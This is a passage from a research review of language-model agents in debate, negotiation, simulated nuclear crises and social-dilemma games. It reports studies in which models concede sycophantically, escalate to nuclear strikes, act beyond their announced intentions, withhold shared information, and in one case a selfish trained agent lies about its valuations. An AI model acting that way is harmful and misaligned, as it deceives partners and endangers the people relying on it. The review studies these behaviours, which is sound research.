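| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exam questions | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
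| Ministral 3 8B, exam questions | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate was less accurate than revising alone in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than it abandoned of its right ones, but accuracy can still fall when most agents are right, because they have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If Qwen's rates on the exam questions stayed the same in every round, the share of agents with the right answer would settle at 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9), or about 59%.

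The most dramatic figure, Ministral's 70%, does not look like conformity. If its copies had followed the majority, they would have agreed more after debate than after revising alone, but agreement was 42% after debate and 55% after revising alone. In another control, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, and their accuracy on arithmetic was only 31.3%. Long passages of other agents' calculations may have confused Ministral.

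Qwen and Llama agreed more after debate than after revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to sycophancy that RLHF instilled, but they tested only tuned models. Their "modal sycophancy rate", which reached 85.5%, also counts agents that adopted the most common answer whether it was right or wrong.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of debate. Three copies of a model answered a question and then debated it for three rounds. In 6,525 debates between copies of open models, the majority answer went from right to wrong in 251 and from wrong to right in 804.

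Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their answers during debate at almost the same rate, 73% and 71%, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities while Sonnet lost 2.2%. How often a model changes its answer is therefore a poor measure of harmful concession unless researchers also record whether the new answer is better.

Li and colleagues also compared debate with revising alone, starting both from the same initial answers. Revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate, but it also left more tied votes. When ties received partial credit, debate ranged from 1.6 points better to 0.4 points worse. Differences in the models, questions or group sizes could explain the contrast with Bertalanič and Fortuna.

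### Persuasion and capitulation

A debater that changes its answer may have found a good argument, or it may have yielded because someone disagreed. One practical test is whether it received anything new. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026) describes a method by Kasprova and colleagues that reduces an agent's influence on the group's answer if its position shifts abruptly without new evidence. This would catch the clearest cases of capitulation, but it would miss an agent that accepts new but obviously flawed reasoning. It could also penalise an agent that noticed its own mistake.

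An experiment can distinguish between these possibilities by controlling what the peer says. The invented rates below illustrate how often two kinds of agent might adopt a peer's answer that differs from their own.

| Peer's message | Agent that weighs arguments | Agent that capitulates |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer with a sound argument | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answer with a flawed argument | 10% | 70% |
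| Wrong answer with no argument | 5% | 70% |

The researchers cannot tell the two agents apart using the first row alone. They would also need to ask each agent to reconsider without hearing from a peer, because models sometimes change their answers when given a second chance. As in tests of group pressure, they should use questions the agent can answer reliably.

In a related test before their debates, Li and colleagues challenged each answer with counterarguments of four strengths, presenting each one either on its own or as the view of two other agents. On a shared set of questions, 21 of 22 models were more likely to change their answers when the same counterargument was attributed to other agents.

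Across 14 models, the extra switching caused by the social cue hardly predicted the share of correct majorities lost in debate (rank correlation 0.02). That share correlated much more strongly with a model's overall tendency to switch (0.86) and with its initial accuracy (−0.79). Weak knowledge and a general readiness to revise answers explain these losses better than sensitivity to the social cue does.

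The sample includes only 14 models, six of which belong to the Qwen family. Stronger counterarguments were also not necessarily sounder, because the strongest version for correcting an answer included an appeal to authority. A model that yielded to it might have been deferring to authority instead of following an argument.

Comparing levels of reasoning effort also helps show how skill affects debate. When Li and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium, the model started with more correct answers, and debate changed its majorities less often. The share of correct majorities it lost fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities it corrected fell from 16.0% to 12.2%.

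### Training agents to reach agreement

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to negotiate, and the agents earned no reward unless they reached an agreement. They started with Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which they call the base model although its developer had already tuned it. Two copies with opposing goals, such as minimising costs and maximising quality, discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed on a concrete plan.

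If the copies had reached agreement, one of them wrote up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they had not, the reward was 0, so a mediocre agreement received a higher reward than an honest failure to agree.

Training compared eight dialogues on the same dilemma by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If seven dialogues score 4 and one fails, the successful ones get about +0.4 each and the failure gets about −2.6, so the algorithm makes the moves in the failed dialogue much less likely. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

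The agreement rate rose from about 92 to 97% during training, and from 91 to 97% on separate test dilemmas. The average number of rounds before agreement fell from about 2.3 to 1.9 in both cases. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to reject deals in which one side gave in unwillingly, but it could have accepted deals in which one side gave in politely and seemed willing.

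In this experiment, agents lost their whole reward if they disagreed. Ordinary preference tuning has no such rule, so the rise to 97% is not evidence that such tuning makes agents concede.

A comparison model in the same study is more relevant to whether habits carry over from users to other agents. The researchers trained it on the same Collective Agency objective, but with single answers to open-ended questions, so it had no practice in negotiation and no penalty for failing to agree. In test negotiations where each model always chose its most probable next token, the starting model took 2.13 rounds to agree, the comparison model 1.73 and the model trained in negotiation 1.60. Most of the speedup therefore appeared without any direct reward for agreement.

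The comparison model also seems to have reached worse agreements. When GPT-5.2 judged how well the solutions resolved the conflict, it chose the comparison model's over the starting model's only about 40% of the time. Training on single answers can apparently change how a model negotiates, and can lead it to settle sooner without reaching a good agreement. However, this training rewarded answers for meeting an objective that includes supporting others, and the model scored its own answers. Training on human raters' milder preference for agreeable answers might not have the same effect.

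### What a base-model or SFT control would add

A base-model control would show whether models concede before any tuning. They may have learned from human writing that negotiations end in compromise and that polite people accept corrections. A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) control matters too, because the examples used at that stage may contain a lot of accommodating language.

The closest existing controls test something simpler than concession between agents. In the side experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the Llama 3 base model yielded more often than the tuned version, but it was responding to a user's suggestion and had nothing to bargain for. The March study of human play did include bargaining, but it tested the models only as predictors.

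Researchers could run the missing test by comparing the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3. Both would get the same unfinished negotiation, with the same private values and latest offer, and researchers would measure how many points each gives up in its reply. For debate, both checkpoints would get the same initial answer and the same sound or flawed objection. If researchers added the base model, all three models would need the same worked examples in their prompts.

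An experiment could then vary where the rival's offer appears, to test whether models concede to other agents because preference tuning taught them to accommodate users. In one version, the offer would arrive as a user message. In the other, the user would ask the model to reply on their behalf and quote the offer in the request. If tuning teaches models to accommodate users in particular, it should increase concessions more in the first version. If it increases them equally in both, the model has learned a more general habit of giving way.

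## Restraint and passivity in simulated international crises

An agent can also concede through passivity, which means failing to act, or to press an assigned interest, when the task calls for it. Researchers can look for passivity in wargames where language models govern rival states. In a study from January 2024, a base model ordered far more nuclear strikes than tuned models did, though much of its play made little sense. In a study from February 2026, one tuned model showed restraint in open-ended crises but escalated sharply in crises with a deadline. Neither study shows that preference tuning makes models passive.

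### Eight nations and an escalation score

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model govern eight fictional nations for fourteen days. Some of the nations had conflicting aims, such as regaining lost territory. Each day, every copy wrote its private reasoning and then chose from a list of 27 actions. It could take up to three a day, plus send any number of messages. All the nations moved at once, and GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences for the next day. The games opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the researchers ran each model ten times with each opening.

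Each action has a severity score. De-escalation, such as opening peace talks, scores −2, and waiting or sending a message scores 0. Posturing, such as building up forces, scores 4. Non-violent escalation scores 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A nation's daily escalation score is the sum of the scores for its actions that day. The table covers games that opened with no incident. The percentages are shares of all actions, and the last row shows what choosing actions at random from the list would produce.

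| Model | Non-violent escalation | Non-nuclear violence | Nuclear strikes | Average daily score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 11.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| Random choice | 22.2% | 14.8% | 7.4% | – |

These results are historical because developers replaced all five models long ago. The most closely matched pair, GPT-4-Base and GPT-4, differs by all of GPT-4's post-training, not just preference tuning.

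Although GPT-3.5 was tuned, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base, with 21 points to 19. But nuclear strikes account for about 11 of GPT-4-Base's points and less than 1 of GPT-3.5's. About half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing.

### What GPT-4-Base was doing

GPT-4-Base could read less text at a time than the other models, so Rivera and colleagues left the list of past actions out of its prompt and gave it only GPT-3.5's daily summaries. It therefore saw the wording of other nations' messages only where a summary repeated it. The same cut caused no significant change in the average score for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, but a base model might depend more on the missing text. In describing the prompts, Rivera and colleagues also mention no worked examples for the base model.

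Some of the base model's output suggests that it was not following the task. In place of its reasoning, it once repeated the instruction to give reasoning and once wrote the opening text of a *Star Wars* film. In one turn it ordered both an attack on another nation and its own disarmament. Its stated reason for one full nuclear attack was world peace. Rivera and colleagues picked these examples because they were strange, so the examples don't show how often such lapses occurred.

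GPT-4-Base also showed little sign of a consistent preference for escalation. It chose nuclear strikes about as often as random choice would, but chose other violence less than half as often as random choice would. A consistent preference would presumably have led to more invasions and blockades too. However, only nations with nuclear weapons could launch a strike, so the true chance rate for strikes is below 7.4%, and the model may have had some leaning towards the nuclear options.

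When the game began with an invasion, all four tuned models had first-day scores 4 to 5.5 points higher than in games with no incident. The base model's score was about the same with the invasion (10.3) as without it (10.8). Like the base models that cooperated at the same rate whatever the payoffs, it may not have been responding to the situation.

It was responding to the game at least some of the time, though, because its score in games with no opening incident rose from 10.8 on the first day to 26.5 on the last. It may have been continuing an increasingly violent story that GPT-3.5 partly wrote. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways such games can fail, since a model's language determines both what a player attempts and what happens next in the simulated world.

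### What a low score can mean

GPT-4's lower score could reflect cooperation with other nations, caution about irreversible acts or a refusal to engage with the crisis. All three would reduce the number of attacks, and the escalation score cannot reliably distinguish them. For example, a nation that shares intelligence, signs a defence agreement and forms an alliance every day scores 12 a day, because each of these actions counts as posturing, while a nation that waits for thirteen days and launches a nuclear attack on the fourteenth averages 4.3 a day.

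Llama-2-Chat shows that this problem occurs in practice. It had the lowest score in the table, even though non-nuclear violence made up a larger share of its actions than of any other tuned model's. Dividing the paper's action counts by its percentages gives about 240 actions per game for Llama-2-Chat and about 760 for GPT-4, including messages. Llama-2-Chat often chose to wait and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4 acted more often and avoided violence. Rivera and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as the exception to a general lack of de-escalation in the games that opened without an incident, so its restraint was at least partly diplomatic.

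They add that people in similar wargames tend to act more cautiously than these models did. By that standard, even the tuned models were not restrained enough. But every nation in a game ran on the same model, so a peaceful model mostly had peaceful neighbours. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a tuned model would stand up to an aggressor that behaves differently.

### Three tuned models in a nuclear crisis

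In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers with roughly Cold War forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options were numbered on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (nuclear war against cities), with a return to the starting positions at 0, all-out conventional war at 100 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not these numbers. The side that chose the action with the higher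 number gained territory. The win counts in the table exclude games between a model and a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Whether or not a game had a deadline, its highest action was typically around 850, a threat against cities, and it never chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini was erratic. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

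GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its median peak was 175 in open-ended games, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them, and 900 in games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. Two of its deadline games reached 1000, but only because the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by up to three steps to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other. (A few of the paper's footnotes describe 1000 as the model's own choice, which contradicts the main text.)

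No model chose any of the eight options below 0, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 therefore showed restraint by applying milder pressure, never by making a formal concession. In negotiation and debate, by contrast, researchers have reported models giving way.

### Did RLHF make GPT-5.2 restrained?

Payne suggests that RLHF contributed to GPT-5.2's restraint. Human raters reward answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest, so a model may learn to value de-escalation for its own sake, even in a simulation where it puts the model at a disadvantage. Because GPT-5.2 escalated under deadlines, Payne proposes that RLHF sets a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban. GPT-5.2 described its 725 choice as a strictly limited attack on military targets, which Payne takes as a sign that the trained preferences still affected what it did.

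He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, because the training details are not public and a different base model could also explain the behaviour. All three players were tuned models, with no base model or SFT checkpoint for comparison. Claude and Gemini escalated readily, so tuning in general cannot explain why GPT-5.2 behaved differently. The cause could be something in OpenAI's preference data, pretraining data or reasoning training.

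Payne also reports that in an earlier prisoner's dilemma study he wrote with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and Google's were ruthless. This suggests that differences between developers persist across model generations, but it doesn't show which part of training produces them.

The threshold version of the hypothesis is also hard to refute, because whether GPT-5.2 holds back or escalates, the result can be explained by placing the crisis below or above its threshold. To test the idea, researchers would have to say in advance which crises should cross the threshold. The comparison of GPT-4 with its base model offers only weak support, since GPT-4 is an older model and its base model may not have followed the task. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed nations and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source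 of escalation by AI players is still unknown.

### Missed opportunities and deliberate restraint

Payne calls GPT-5.2 "pathologically passive" in open-ended games because it kept underestimating its rivals' resolve, announced restraint and then acted accordingly. It also lost every open-ended game against another model, but losing does not prove passivity. Under Payne's rules, a player who consistently takes milder actions than its rival loses territory, so a model that refuses to use nuclear weapons against a rival that uses them is likely to lose however well it understands the situation. Payne assumes that each leader's goal is the state's security but notes that the code does not make this explicit. A model whose first priority was avoiding nuclear war could have been pursuing that goal successfully while it lost.

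A better measure would count missed opportunities, the turns on which a model could have served its stated goal with consequences it was willing to accept. For example, a rival might launch a major conventional assault (80) and the model might answer with military exercises (40). If the model's goal was to hold the territory without nuclear war, it missed an opportunity, because it could have matched the assault without using nuclear weapons. If the rival instead uses a nuclear weapon (450) and the model answers with all-out conventional war (100), stopping there looks like deliberate restraint, because the model has used every non-nuclear means it had.

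The forecasts in Payne's design can help explain a mild response. If a model forecasts a diplomatic protest and its rival invades, the model has misjudged the rival. If it forecasts the invasion and still responds mildly, it has either chosen restraint or failed to act on its forecast. Its private reasoning may help show which, although a model's stated reasons do not always explain its choices.

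GPT-5.2 shows signs of both misjudgement and restraint. Its rivals' actions were on average 43 points higher than it had forecast, and 11% of its forecasts were at least 200 points too low, compared with 6% of Claude's. Those large misses account for at least half of its average error, so the error was concentrated in a small share of forecasts. In other turns, GPT-5.2 acknowledged that Claude might read its restraint as weakness and held back anyway, or wrote that it would not start a nuclear spiral while conventional responses remained.

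Rivera and colleagues suggest making such comparisons fairer by pausing a game just before a possible escalation and running the same moment many times. If researchers gave that moment to a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a preference-tuned checkpoint, all three would face the same threat. Researchers should also count waiting, diplomacy and unusable answers separately.

### Deadlines and stakes

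If a model's restraint reflects a stable preference, it should persist through moderate changes in the situation. GPT-5.2 was less restrained in games with deadlines, but those games also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the change. The table shows the most escalatory action it took in each kind of crisis.

| Crisis | Deadline | What the prompt puts at stake | GPT-5.2's peak |
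|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | The confidence of allies | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Global standing | 175–450 |
| Resources | 15 turns | The last deposits of vital minerals | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | A strategic territory with nuclear forces nearby | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The government and national independence | 725–1000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | Survival of an imminent nuclear attack | 950–1000 |

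The peaks are higher when the stakes are higher, as well as when there is a deadline. In the first-strike crisis, models are told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that launches may be following instructions. In the regime-survival crisis, they are told that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, but thinks deadlines are the main cause because each model behaved consistently across the scenarios.

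The resource crisis is the best evidence for his view, since GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even though neither annihilation nor the fall of the government was threatened. But under its prompt, whoever holds more territory on turn 15 takes everything. Even a player with fixed preferences has a reason to escalate near such a deadline, because the rival has no time left to retake the territory or, as in the last round of a repeated game, to retaliate.

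A known turn limit was not enough by itself to make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons. Open-ended games could last at most 40 turns. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the alliance crisis, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125) in all 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. But both sides were equally restrained, so neither faced the kind of pressure that Claude or Gemini applied.

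To separate the two causes, researchers could add a 15-turn deadline to the alliance crisis and remove the one from the regime-survival crisis, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. If GPT-5.2 escalated in the alliance crisis only when it had a deadline, the deadline would explain the change. If it escalated in the regime-survival crisis with or without a deadline, the stakes or the wording would be enough to cause escalation. Each version would need many games, because Payne's 21 games include only two between GPT-5.2 and its rivals for each deadline crisis.

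## What training on other rewards does to cooperation

Most current assistants go through both preference tuning and reasoning training, which rewards correct final answers. Later stages can change how a model cooperates, as the instruction-following stage after RLHF did in Nemotron-Cascade. Human feedback is therefore only one possible cause of a finished assistant's behaviour. Some experiments compare reasoning models with ordinary chat models, and others train models directly on games, which makes it easier to tell what a particular reward does.

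### Free-riding among reasoning models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose one of two institutions and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's pool. Each pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the institution's members shared it equally. If all seven agents chose the same institution, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

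In one of the institutions, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent gave another member one token as a reward or took three away as punishment. The design follows an earlier experiment in which nearly all the human participants eventually joined the sanctioning institution. The prompt contained the rules, recent results and a request to justify each decision, but it didn't suggest a goal.

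| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Joined the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
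| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

The first four are ordinary chat models and the rest are reasoning models. Every chat model contributed more on average than every reasoning model, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly exceeded the human average of 18.3. People mostly punished, whereas the chat models relied much more on rewards.

"Free-rider" describes o1-mini, whose contributions fell to nothing over the game, but not all of the reasoning models. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever the others did. Its average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The high-effort result comes from a single run, so the rise could be due to chance. The o1-preview result also comes from a single run.

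In that run, o3-mini swung between large contributions and almost none. It earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Punishment probably explains the loss, because each token spent on it reduces the group's total earnings by four.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' justifications. Agents whose cooperation collapsed cited the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents whose cooperation increased. But the cooperative models also gave reasons for their choices, so stating reasons does not necessarily lead to free-riding. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the chat and reasoning models may differ in size, data and every other stage of training.

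### Reasoning in the prompt and reasoning in training

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests both models that are prompted to reason before answering and models that are trained to do so. Its title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly in a public goods game gave more than people who took longer. Researchers still debate how to interpret that result.

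In a one-round game, each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them to a pool that was doubled and shared equally. A player who contributed therefore lost 50 points and gave each of the others 50. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials. When the prompt required it to list five or six reasoning steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33%.

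The weights stayed the same, so the prompt must have caused this drop. But the steps could also have introduced a selfish goal. In one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions had not told the model to be selfish.

In another test, Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which more than halved its cooperation rate. This is weaker evidence that reflection makes a model selfish. Nearly all the first answers were cooperative, so a model that sometimes changes its answer just because it is asked again would also cooperate less. Repeating the test with a model that usually defects would help distinguish the two explanations.

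Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers. Each cell gives the cooperation rate without reasoning, then with it.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

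The OpenAI results suggest that much of the difference in cooperation between o1 and GPT-4o comes from reasoning before answering. In the public goods game, o1 cooperated 76 points less often than GPT-4o, but prompting GPT-4o to reason in fifteen steps lowered its rate by 63 points without further training. That leaves a gap of 13 points (95% interval about 1 to 25). Reasoning training may therefore have reduced cooperation mainly by making o1 reason without being asked. This estimate is rough because the two models may differ in other ways and o1 did not receive the prompt that required numbered steps.

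Reasoning does not always reduce cooperation this much. Turning on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which keeps the model the same, lowered cooperation by only 4 and 6 points. GPT-4o and Claude both cooperated almost always when they answered directly, but reasoning changed their cooperation by very different amounts. Step-by-step prompts switched Llama-3-70B from always cooperating to always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so a large drop does not require a reasoning model.

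Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback taught models to give spontaneously, but they did not test any base models. DeepSeek-V3 is a tuned chat model and still cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, which also makes the explanation less convincing. The kind of game may matter more for this model, since it contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens in the repeated game with sanctions.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. GPT-4o began by cooperating about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. In mixed groups, GPT-4o gradually cooperated less and o1 more, until their rates were close. With two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Neither model followed a fixed rule, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they were reciprocating or just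 conforming to the group.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and more recent results are mixed. The six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 always defected in single-round dilemmas, which fits the pattern. But GPT-5 and the other four models in Pal and colleagues' study always kept cooperating after mutual cooperation when the prompt was neutral. The difference between single-round and repeated games could explain these mixed results, because a model that reasons about its own payoff may also cooperate to increase that payoff in later rounds.

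### When helping costs nothing

A model that defects in a social dilemma may be pursuing its own payoff, since cooperating would reduce it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed this trade-off. They had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. The copies held different pieces, and a public directory listed which copy had each one. The copies could request and send information and submit tasks as often as they liked without penalty, and they kept any information they sent.

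The instructions told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others. An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so sending information neither helped nor harmed the sender. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks. The models completed 6% to 79% of that number.

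Low output could mean that agents were unwilling to share or that they handled the work badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, so low output could not come from failures to ask and might mean that agents were withholding information. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, so agents could not withhold anything and any shortfall had to come from poor requesting or submitting.

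The table gives output as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks. The last two columns show the effects of explicit instructions and payments for sharing, with nothing automated.

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
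| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are competent but fail to cooperate. All three did very well when the system answered requests for them and poorly when they had to answer requests themselves. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at making requests.

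The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the agents' private thoughts from each round for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's thoughts and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. But o3 may also have misunderstood the rules. It once planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although agents kept the pieces they sent.

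Unwillingness is a poor explanation for o3-mini's results. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system made requests automatically, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained the same kind of language. With automatic requests, it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already held every piece, which withholding cannot explain. The automatic requests may have produced more messages than it could handle. A fairer test would give each model the same small number of requests and count the truthful replies.

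The explicit instructions told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks as soon as they could. These instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. The payment gave the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, while a completed task earned $10,000. The payment nearly tripled o3's output, but o3 still reached only half the program's output.

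Yadav and colleagues argue that instructions mainly help models that lack competence and payments mainly help models that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this account. However, the paper classifies GPT-5-mini and o3-mini as unwilling, and both gained more from the instructions than from the payments. Both models may have needed to be told what cooperation involved.

Capability and cooperation had no clear relationship in the experiment. Across the eight models, output had a correlation of only 0.16 with Chatbot Arena ratings, a measure of general ability. Reasoning models were among both the best and the worst performers. DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's dilemmas, completed 70% of the possible tasks here when the system made the requests. So a model that won't give up its own points can still share freely when it loses nothing by doing so.

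### Training on a player's own payoff

Training the same model on different rewards gives clearer evidence of cause than comparing released models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this with open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

In the study's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt called the actions A and B. Each model played against itself and was trained by reinforcement learning, with each player's own points as its reward. At first, all the models earned more than two constant defectors would, but they drifted towards defection as training continued. They also learned to claim as much as possible in two games about dividing goods. In one, the players truthfully told each other how much they valued some coins, and then each tried to take all the coins.

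A selfish player can do best by cooperating with a partner that punishes defection, so a selfish reward does not have to lead to this result. But ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. Defecting earns more before the partner has learned to retaliate, so both copies learn to defect and end up with 1 point a round instead of 3.

Piche and colleagues tried two ways of changing this. The simpler one rewarded each player for the combined points of both. Agents trained this way cooperated fully with each other in the coin game, but selfishly trained agents easily exploited them.

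The other method, Advantage Alignment, accounts for the fact that the partner is learning too. It uses the advantage of a move, which is how much better a player did after the move than in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely in proportion to the player's own advantage, A₁(t) in round t. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t).

Here A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, S(t) is a discounted sum of the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, and β and γ are positive constants. S(t) is positive if the game has gone well for the player so far and negative if it has gone badly.

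As an invented example, suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the player and +3 for the partner, and that βγ is 1. If earlier rounds went well and S is +1, the total is −1 + 3 × 1 = 2, so training makes cooperation more likely. If they went badly and S is −1, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, so training makes it less likely. The player thus learns to help a partner only after being treated well. A partner that learns from its own results then has a reason to treat the player well.

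In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to play tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator, and a constant defector could exploit them only in the first round. In six of eight training runs, the agents reached the highest average reward when playing themselves. In one of the division games, their strategy was closer to Grim Trigger, since a single defection could end cooperation for good.

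Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish Qwen 2.5 7B agent against two kinds of partner that could not learn. Against GPT-5 nano in the coin game, Qwen learned to take more than its share, sometimes by lying about how much the coins were worth to it. They ran this test only once because of its cost. Against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the selfish agent learned to cooperate, because that was the best response to a partner that retaliated. This result comes from six runs, all against agents that had already learned to cooperate well.

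The selfish agents and the tit-for-tat agents earned the same points for the same outcomes and differed only in the rule they used to learn from those points. Knowing what a developer rewards is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will cooperate.

### Rewarding moral conduct

Developers can also reward cooperation directly instead of hoping it emerges from training on a player's payoff. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small tuned model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They called the actions "action1" and "action2" and had the model play against a tit-for-tat program. They did five training runs for each type of reward.

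| Reward | What counted in each round | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own points | To defect |
| Deontological | A penalty of 3 for defecting after the partner had cooperated | To avoid the penalty, and to cooperate in general |
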